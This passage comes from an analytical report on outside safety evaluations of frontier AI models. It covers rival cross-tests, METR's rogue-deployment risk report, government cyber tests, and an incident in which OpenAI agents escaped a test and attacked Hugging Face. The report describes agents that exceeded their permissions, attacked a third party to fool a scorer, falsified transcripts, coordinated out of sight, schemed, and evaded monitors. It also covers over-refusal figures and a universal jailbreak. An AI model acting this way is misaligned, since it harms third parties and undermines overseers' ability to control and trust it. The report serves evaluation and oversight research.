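Anthropic, meanwhile, found that o3 refused too much. In its high-stakes scenarios, o3 received a high score for inappropriate refusal in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies could be right because they measured different kinds of refusal. OpenAI mostly counted refusals to guess at a fact, while Anthropic counted refusals of harmless requests, often in areas such as cybersecurity that can look dangerous. Someone who read only one report would probably get the wrong idea of which company's models were more willing to help.

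### Two reports on the same models

| Model | Bowman and colleagues (Anthropic) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Careful about misuse; least sycophantic; most inappropriate refusals | Resists jailbreaks; schemes little; hallucinates more than Claude |
| o4-mini | Level with Claude or better in the summary, worse on many measures in the details | Resists jailbreaks; weak on scheming and factual questions |
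| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Too willing to help with misuse | Easier to jailbreak; hallucinate less than o3 about people |
| Claude Opus 4 | Resists misuse better than GPT-4.1; prone to encouraging delusions | Follows system prompts well; refuses many factual questions; schemes more with reasoning on |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | About as careful as o3 about misuse | Follows system prompts well; refuses many factual questions; schemes little |

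The row for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is probably the most useful because two companies with different tests and opposite commercial interests both found these models easier to misuse than o3. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic published separate reports in parallel, although both called the work a joint evaluation. They did not agree on a common set of tests or write a shared conclusion. They exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings, but readers cannot tell whether anything changed as a result. To write a joint report, they would have had to settle some of their differences, including whether Claude's refusals were a strength or a weakness.

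Each company could interpret the other's findings in its own way. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's misuse tests broadly matched its own efforts to reduce disallowed content, "such as hate speech or illicit advice". This was a mild description, since the results included GPT-4.1 explaining how to weaponise anthrax. OpenAI did link to Anthropic's report and recommend that people read both, so it was not hiding the findings. It also concluded that reasoning models tended to perform best, which suited a company that had launched GPT-5, with reasoning built in, earlier that month. But its own scheming tests showed no consistent advantage for reasoning. In another test, where the model plays a maths tutor who must not give away the answer, Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning did much better than Claude Opus 4 with reasoning.

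Some journalists then treated the two reports as one. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) credited OpenAI with a sentence that Anthropic had written. VentureBeat reported that both companies had found reasoning models, including Claude 4, resistant to jailbreaks, even though Anthropic had turned Claude's reasoning off for its main audit.

### How good a check is a rival?

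A competitor has the skill to find faults in a model and something to gain from publishing them. It also has a reason to be lenient, because the company it criticises is testing the competitor's models at the same time and may do so again next year. Anthropic rated o3 as highly as its own models, and OpenAI corrected grading errors that had counted against Claude. A fair tester would do both, but so would a lenient one, and I don't think the reports show which kind of tester either company was.

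The stakes were also low. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1, and both companies said their newer models had improved on some of the problems. A company can accept criticism of an older model much more easily than criticism of one it is about to launch. A better test of rivals' candour would be a serious finding about an unreleased model that its developer badly wanted to sell.

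Unfamiliarity with the other company's models also caused problems. Anthropic ran most of its tests through a text-only set-up built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with their tools in about 6% of all conversations. In SHADE-Arena, where a model has to complete a harmful side task without another AI noticing, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's and so looked more dangerous. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their set-up, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. OpenAI's own engineers might well have got better results from o3.

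Tests can also be too specific to the models they were built around. OpenAI's testers found many of their trick conversations by attacking OpenAI's models, then replayed them word for word to Claude. OpenAI acknowledged that this makes Claude's good results on conflicting instructions less impressive. Anthropic similarly built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems. A developer may therefore be good at finding the weaknesses a rival's model shares with its own but miss those that only the rival's model has.

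Both companies acknowledged most of these limits. Neither aimed to make exact comparisons or estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use. Bowman and colleagues said their auditor's scores were meaningless as absolute values because they depended so heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of starting prompts. They were also unsure how many problems their tests had missed and how many the artificial scenarios had provoked. OpenAI warned against sweeping claims and noted that models sometimes guessed they were being tested.

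The companies disagreed somewhat about what to do next. OpenAI saw the exercise as a valuable way to evaluate safety across the industry, and thought that standard testing software would make future rounds easier. Anthropic expected such exchanges to remain a small part of its safety work because they take so much organising, and suggested that publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better. OpenAI also said that the problems Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities, so the public may have learned more from the exchange than OpenAI did.

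### Was there a second round?

News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no sign that the companies completed another round or that other developers joined them. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the exercise, both wanted to test future models and cover more subjects, and hoped that other companies would follow, according to TechBriefly (2025). But relations were already strained. In the same month that the reports came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a suspected breach of Anthropic's terms, according to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*.

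The two companies came close to a second exchange. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had been negotiating before that summer's security incidents at OpenAI. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean account of the story, describes a legally binding agreement that lawyers for both sides worked on early in the year. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the other's data. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* adds that the deal excluded unreleased models, so the tests, like those in the first round, would have come too late to inform a release.

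The deal's outcome is unclear. The Information's source did not know whether the companies had finalised it before the incidents, and both companies declined to comment. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the talks as ongoing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but he relied on another outlet's summary, so this is weak evidence.

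Ehsan's suggestions about why rivals might hold back are more useful. A company that tests a competitor's model learns where that model's safeguards fail, and could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation. The promise not to keep data looks like an attempt to prevent such imitation. Elon Musk raised another concern, liability, when he proposed that competitors review each other's models before release. If a rival warns that a model is dangerous and the developer releases it anyway, the warning could become evidence in court. This might make developers take warnings seriously, but it also gives them a reason not to ask for any. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also worried that cooperation between leading developers could break competition law.

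OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), but no published cross-tests had followed by early December. For its next outside evaluations, OpenAI chose organisations that do not sell competing models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that, besides the pilots with Apollo Research and Transluce, OpenAI had signed agreements with METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo's access will include some unreleased OpenAI models.

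## What changes when an outside body or several governments issue the report?

An outside body such as METR or Apollo Research has less to gain from an embarrassing result than a rival developer does. It can also put the same questions to several developers and publish what it learns in one place. METR did this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Four companies in one report

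In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined how much danger came from the AI agents that these companies were using internally. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The report covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how quickly AI was progressing.

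METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report and issued it in its own name on 19 May. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a notice and did not ask for their approval, though it made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR's report covered a group of companies over a period of time rather than the launch of one model, so METR could assess models that no customer had used. It looked for the ingredients of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence by what harmful actions agents could take (means), whether they might try (motive), and whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards (opportunity).

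METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), an update for its supporters, summarises the findings. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but it varied in quality and had weaknesses that an agent might exploit.

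METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

### What four companies add, and what the total hides

Any of the four companies could have reported similar findings about its own agents, but cheating on hard tasks by one company's agents may be due to a fault in that company's training. If agents from every company cheat, the cause is more likely to be something the companies have in common. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

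The lack of power-seeking across four companies is also more reassuring than it would be at one, but only if the companies looked for it and told METR what they found. METR drew its incidents from public documents, private company reports and its own tests. It also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, which matters because monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble. An outside issuer can ask for more than a company publishes, but it still has to trust the company on some of the most important facts.

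Readers learn much less about how the companies differ, because METR tried not to invite "salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". A reader who learns that monitoring was "of variable quality" cannot tell whether one company had poor monitoring or all four had gaps in different places. A regulator would want to know which, in order to decide whether to put pressure on one company or set a standard for all of them.

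Anthropic is a partial exception because one of its employees had separately arranged for a METR researcher to spend several weeks inside the company testing its monitoring, and METR included the results. The researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort, though METR thought that current models would find this very hard. As a result, readers can most easily identify weaknesses at the company that gave METR the most access, which may discourage other companies from giving similar access.

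METR also allowed any company to leave silently at any point before it had approved non-public information for the report. This right affects what readers can infer from the companies that stayed. Suppose that in a series of such exercises, 30 companies in 100 receive an alarming private report, and half of those 30 then leave. Of the 85 that remain, 15 have alarming reports, or about 18% instead of 30%. In general, if a share *a* of companies have alarming results and a fraction *e* of those leave, the share among the companies that stay is

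*a*(1 − *e*) / (1 − *ae*)

if no company with a reassuring result leaves. No evidence suggests that a company left METR's pilot, but METR's terms would have let one do so without readers finding out.

METR openly acknowledges other compromises. The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting detail was therefore removed without a note. METR also dropped some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It explains that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and it stands by its conclusions.

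METR has an interest in how readers see its own work, too. It calls the report "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date" in the update for supporters, but warns in the report's summary that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Both statements may be true, but a donor who read only the update would probably be more confident in the report than someone who had read that warning.

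### When two governments test one model

Government institutes have also issued joint reports on single models. In late 2024 the American and British institutes, both then called AI Safety Institutes, together tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They had access to o1 for a limited period and gave OpenAI their findings before the model came out on 5 December. NIST did not publish *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* until 18 December.

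The two institutes ran separate tests and published the results together. They compared o1 with two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Institute and subject | Tasks | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, cyber | 40 public challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK, cyber | The "apprentice"-level tasks in a set of 47, mostly private | 36% | 46% |
| US, AI development | Public challenges in improving a machine-learning model | 48% | 49% |
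| UK, software engineering | Private tasks | 50% | 67% |
| UK, general reasoning | Private tasks | 57% | 58% |

The figures for AI development measure how much o1 improved another model, on a scale where 100% is the greatest improvement humans have achieved. The other figures are percentages of tasks solved.

The American institute found o1 ten percentage points ahead of the best comparison model on cyber tasks, and the British institute found it ten points behind. If they had published only the average of their results, o1 and the best comparison models would have tied at 40.5%, and readers would not have known that the institutes disagreed.

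The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. o1 solved 18 of the 40 American challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. Three of o1's 18 were cryptography problems that no other model solved, so without them its lead would have been 15 to 14. All the American challenges were public, so some could have been in the models' training data, while 32 of the 47 British tasks were private. The British figures also cover only one level of difficulty.

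The software around the model may also have affected the results. The version of o1 that OpenAI provided to the institutes had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so they adapted their agent designs to help it recover from errors. NIST cautions that a version better optimised for tools might do better on many of the tests. The results therefore apply to the version tested, which may not have behaved exactly like the one OpenAI sold.

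Chance could explain the rest. On the American challenges, o1 solved everything that the best comparison model solved, plus four more. If the two models were equally good, either one would have been equally likely to be the model that solved each of those four, and the same model would have solved all four one time in eight. NIST warns that smaller differences may fall within the margin of error. The two results look contradictory, but both are compatible with o1 being about as capable as the other models, which is roughly what the institutes concluded.

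The joint label also suggests more agreement than there was. The overall conclusion makes an exception for o1's extra ability in cryptography, a finding that rests on the American challenges. The biology section contains only American findings, because the British institute chose not to publish its own at the time. NIST does not give a reason, and readers cannot tell whether the unpublished findings agreed with the American ones.

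### A common method without a common verdict

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of institutes, has since tried to make such results easier to compare. Its *Best Practice* distinguishes between how testers get answers from a model and how they mark them. Marking should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders, but prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best.

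This rule would have let the two institutes give o1 different prompts and tools, and helped readers see which differences were deliberate. But the guidance covers only automated tests with ready-made questions, not tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or the interpretation of results. It therefore excludes much of what matters in a frontier safety evaluation, including many of the tasks the institutes gave o1.

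The members met in Seoul in 2026 and plan to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Some institutes also publish separately from the network. Singapore's published advice on testing whole AI systems, France's wrote about priorities for evaluators with limited resources, and Canada's wrote about what evaluators should disclose. The Canadian institute argues for maximum transparency, with exceptions for material that could be misused, such as biological datasets. The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold test questions, but a weaker reason to leave out a general conclusion, as the British institute did with o1.

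Ten governments can agree more easily on how to score a test than on whether a particular company's model is dangerous. A shared method still helps, because readers can then compare the reports each government issues on its own.

### Britain's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and called it a large advance in cyber ability. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, so an outside evaluator was useful to them as well as to people who feared the company was hiding something.

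AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it. The Decoder reported that the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025.

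These results supported Anthropic's claim that the model was a real advance. However, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the simulated network had no active defences. A real company may have staff and software looking for intruders, so the 3 in 10 may overstate the danger to a well-defended company. AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so the figure may understate what an attacker with more money could do to a poorly defended company.

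AISI then gave the same test to a competitor's model, which Anthropic could not have done as credibly. At the end of April it announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A second company therefore had a model at a similar level within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. AISI concluded that cyber ability was increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, other developers will probably reach that level too, and Anthropic's precautions for its own model can address only a small part of the problem.

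In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 in the same round of results. With only ten attempts, these scores are uncertain:

| Model | Complete attacks | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
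| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals are exact binomial intervals and treat the attempts as independent. Even the rise from three successes to six is weak evidence on its own. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally able, a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The case for a real improvement is stronger because the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, including the earlier Mythos Preview. The change in GPT-5.5's score from two to three means very little.

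AISI tests many companies' models on similar tasks, so it can also estimate how fast the whole field is advancing. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, which implies nearly threefold growth in a year. In February 2026 it cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, although AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether this is the start of a faster trend.

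AISI made the February estimate internally and disclosed it only after those two models had overtaken it. Governments can have good reasons to withhold such work for a while, but readers cannot assume that a public body will warn them promptly.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published a report on the incident, so readers could compare the two accounts.

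The outsiders were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, who took part under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out their terms in detail.

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | The company, with outside advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike | Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood |
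| Time on site | The company investigated its own systems | Six days over three visits |
| Payment | The company's own report | No fee; about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits |
| Period | Early May to late July | 26 June to 13 July |
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Emphasis | How the agents got out, which signals OpenAI missed, and what it will change | How the agents cooperated, reasoned and tried to hide their actions |
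| Influence on the other report | Could redact non-public information and comment on the text | Informed OpenAI's analysis, but did not see its report before publication |

Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators used most of the credits to have AI agents read the records and warned that this could weaken their findings.

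The two reports differ most on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check whether they had obtained them honestly. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

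OpenAI's next step depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were only trying to get the answers, keeping the answers out of reach would remove much of the incentive. If they were trying to deceive whoever marked the test, OpenAI would also have to worry about whether it can trust the records its agents leave. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, always on a small scale.

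Hugging Face's own account, published in July, also described the agents as looking for answers, and Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, an employee who worked on it, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face could study what happened on its servers, but the outside investigators had the agents' private reasoning, which is much better evidence of motive. OpenAI had the reasoning too. Its report says less about the agents' efforts to fool the scorer, but it discusses at length how agents learn to get rewards in unintended ways, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* notes that the company blamed a failure of alignment as much as a failure of security.

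OpenAI's own report contains some of the most damaging facts about the company's conduct. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, reports that a team inside OpenAI had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to agents that were using an internal service as an unauthorised message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI and the outside investigators had agreed that the investigators would not judge its safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to fix the problems. The investigators also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. An outside issuer can therefore report on the agents in much more depth and still leave readers dependent on the developer for the record of its own mistakes.

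The investigators also did not examine what happened after 13 July, when agents compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, thought this was probably more important for judging the incident's severity. His view deserves some weight because Redwood's chief scientist was one of the investigators, so he had no obvious reason to belittle their work.

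### Six days and thirty quotations

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, with some overlap, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for agents that used the main message board.

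The new data changed their account. Cotra told reporters that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. Until the third visit, for example, they thought one recurring name referred to a phase of a project, but it usually referred to an agent coordinating much of the work. If OpenAI had ended the investigation after the first visit, the same three people could have published an equally independent report that got important parts of the incident wrong.

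The investigators still lacked some evidence. They could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had shut that model down and blocked its own researchers from using it too. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but not collect it themselves. However, they traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board. This meant they did not have to rely only on OpenAI's assurance that the data was nearly complete.

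OpenAI also influenced what readers saw. The investigators' private report to the company had more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They acknowledged that their concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their substantive claims.

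Cotra wrote more freely when giving her personal opinion in a post for Planned Obsolescence. She called the attack "an absolutely wild incident" and, in the subtitle, a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI's comments may partly explain the joint report's more restrained tone, but three authors would probably have written more cautiously than one even without them.

METR's terms with OpenAI changed between reports that year. OpenAI could redact this report. It had no right to approve the Frontier Risk Report in May, but it did have that right over the June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Standards such as AEF-1 are meant to make such terms more uniform.

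Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credited OpenAI with inviting respected researchers but objected that the company responsible for the incident had chosen its investigators and decided what they could see. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, rejected the argument that commercial secrets rule out deeper access, saying that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also care about intellectual property. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use the lessons to better support future investigations. In July, METR had asked companies to log such incidents routinely and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's own investigation.

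## What makes an evaluator independent of the developer?

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack took no fee from OpenAI and reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI selected the transcripts they read and limited how many quotations they could publish. Most evaluators are likewise independent in only some respects, so it helps to check nine things separately: who owns the evaluator, what other business it does with the developer, who chooses the question and method, what evidence the evaluator sees, who controls the text, what the developer can remove, whether the evaluator may disclose the terms of its work, how staff move between the two, and what happens to an evaluator that reports bad news.

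Financial auditors have worked on this problem for much longer. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, they look out for five threats to their objectivity, and all five can arise in AI evaluation:

- Self-interest: the evaluator gains or loses by the result, for instance because it hopes for another contract.
- Self-review: the evaluator judges work it helped to produce, such as a safeguard it designed.
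- Advocacy: the evaluator promotes the developer's position and then finds it awkward to report against it.
- Familiarity: the evaluator has become so close to the developer's staff that it believes them too readily.
- Intimidation: the evaluator fears a lawsuit, the loss of access or some other punishment.

AI evaluators have begun to write their own conditions for their work. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, openness about methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, has published an account of how it applies each part. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026 from more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, sets five conditions for evaluators who work inside a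 developer. The conditions are that evaluators are independent and control their own text, developers bring in several evaluators and let them disagree publicly, methods and terms are disclosed, evaluators are protected from retaliation, and evaluators have the same access as the developer's own highly privileged staff.

People from METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed the letter, and better access and safer funding would help their organisations. Developers have given their view through the Frontier Model Forum and in OpenAI posts. Both sides have an interest in the rules, so the reasons for a rule are a better guide to its merit than who supports it.

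### Ownership, other business and staff

Ownership is the easiest part of independence to check. A developer that owned an evaluator, or appointed its board, could replace managers who embarrassed it. The letter therefore rules out evaluators that frontier developers own or govern, and SecureBio gives developers no organisational or financial control over its assessments. In January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose but can also take investors. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) already ruled out grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, apart from payment for the work itself. Neither the letter nor Apollo's rules would forbid an investor with a large stake in a developer from also backing an evaluator, though the letter's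 signatories would expect the evaluator to disclose the conflict.

An evaluator's other business with a developer can matter more than the evaluation fee. A consultancy that earns $1 million from testing a developer's model and $20 million from selling the developer's products has little financial reason to write a harsh report. The letter says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. The signatories wanted to exclude this kind of relationship, though it doesn't show that Accenture will go easy on Anthropic. If the joint group also promotes Claude to customers,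 it adds an advocacy threat.

Evaluators differ on whether to accept payment for evaluations. SecureBio accepts it for some work, METR takes no money from AI companies, and Apollo generally asks for a fair market rate. All three refuse to let payment depend on the findings, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) makes the same promise. This removes the most obvious financial incentive to skew the findings, but a small evaluator may still depend on getting the next contract, a risk raised in Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

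Self-review is harder to spot because the work that causes it is often useful. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its training runs and will also publish its findings, and ITPro reports that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. If Goodfire later evaluated the safety of one of those models, it would partly be judging its own work. A similar problem arises if an organisation designs tests for a developer's internal use and then reviews whether the developer's testing is sound. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) treats both as proper work for outsiders. It calls for independent judgement but has no specific rule against hiring the same organisation for both. The simplest safeguard is to have one organisation do the work and another judge it.

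Staff who move between a developer and an evaluator bring existing relationships with them, and sometimes end up reviewing their own work. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods before people evaluate a developer they have left or join one they have evaluated. Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating it. This rule would exclude a former employee who still holds shares, but not a tester who hopes to be hired by the developer.

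A long cooling-off period keeps out people whose skills evaluators need. The Frontier Model Forum notes that experts who can both bring out a model's abilities and understand a field such as biosecurity are still scarce, and someone who has worked at a developer may know exactly where to look for problems. Barring former employees from evaluating their old company's models for about a year, while letting them work on others, would preserve most of the benefit of a longer cooling-off period.

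Developers also worry that people moving between evaluators and rival developers could expose trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, one proposal in the autumn 2026 talks would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This might protect secrets, but it would make the evaluator more dependent on a single developer and less able to compare companies.

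### The question and the evidence

Even a completely honest AI evaluator can reach the wrong conclusion if it answers a convenient question or sees only part of the evidence. The five auditing threats don't fully account for this because they describe pressures on an auditor's judgement. Company law in many countries gives auditors a right to see the accounts, but AI evaluators usually have no comparable right.

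A developer's choices can shape an outside test, as they did when AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that got past the safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests in the test. AISI devised the attack, but OpenAI supplied the requests. This hardly weakens the result, because one successful attack is enough to show that safeguards can fail. The developer's choice of what to test matters most when the result is reassuring. If AISI had failed to break the safeguards, readers would have learned only that they held for the requests OpenAI had supplied.

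Evaluators can keep control of their testing in several ways. SecureBio chooses its own methods and keeps a private set of tasks that no outside organisation sees. It compares scores on those tasks with scores on its other tasks, because a gap could mean that a model had already seen some of the material. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set the criteria for judging a system, instead of only checking it against the company's. AISI has its own list of priority risks and its own reasons for retesting a model, such as the model being connected to a new tool.

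The Frontier Model Forum gives developers more discretion. It says outsiders' own methods can reveal risks that internal tests miss, but that targeted confirmation of a developer's work may be enough for models far from a danger threshold. The evidence that a model is far from the threshold will often come from the developer's own tests, so a developer that underestimated its model could sincerely decide that it needed less outside scrutiny.

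OpenAI also asks evaluators measuring its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. This is reasonable, given how much elicitation affects scores. In one AISI cyber evaluation, raising the token limit per attempt from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. An evaluator that runs a Codex baseline alongside its own set-up loses little independence. If it had time for only one set-up, though, its result would depend on software that OpenAI writes and can change.

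Access has become more important because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this particularly weakens tests for deception, since a model may behave well only during the test. OpenAI reports an example in which Apollo told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might block its release, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its private reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. If Apollo had seen only the answers, it would have had much less reason to doubt this reassuring result.

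Developers and evaluators disagree sharply about how much access is enough. The Frontier Model Forum recommends "only the minimum information necessary". The letter asks for access to the systems, data, tools and physical spaces available to a developer's senior risk staff, except for customer and other third-party data. METR wrote in October that evaluators should ideally have code and infrastructure access comparable to an employee's, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

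The developers' main worry is legitimate, because every outsider who holds a company's secrets is another person they could be stolen from. But someone has to decide what information is necessary before anyone knows what is wrong, and an evaluator can't request a document it doesn't know exists. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argued in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that evaluators should be able to talk freely to staff because employees "help you find your blind spots".

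### Who controls the words

Editorial control means deciding what the report concludes, while a redaction right lets the developer remove particular information. The two can be hard to separate, because a developer can change what readers conclude by removing evidence. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information before publication, but doesn't let them use redaction to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. It also says whether redactions materially affect its conclusions, and publishes its own report alongside the company's to keep its findings from being taken out of context.

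The letter's signatories would allow redaction only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. They also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the developer's board. Brundage and colleagues would let boards, executives and sometimes regulators read the full report. Such access would stop managers from hiding a problem from their directors, but it wouldn't help the public.

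OpenAI's terms in 2025 were much stricter. The company said it reviewed and approved outside publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it published excerpts from its contracts. Evaluators needed written approval before publishing. The terms defined OpenAI's confidential information to include the evaluator's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models, and the terms of the agreement.

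Two details could matter a great deal:

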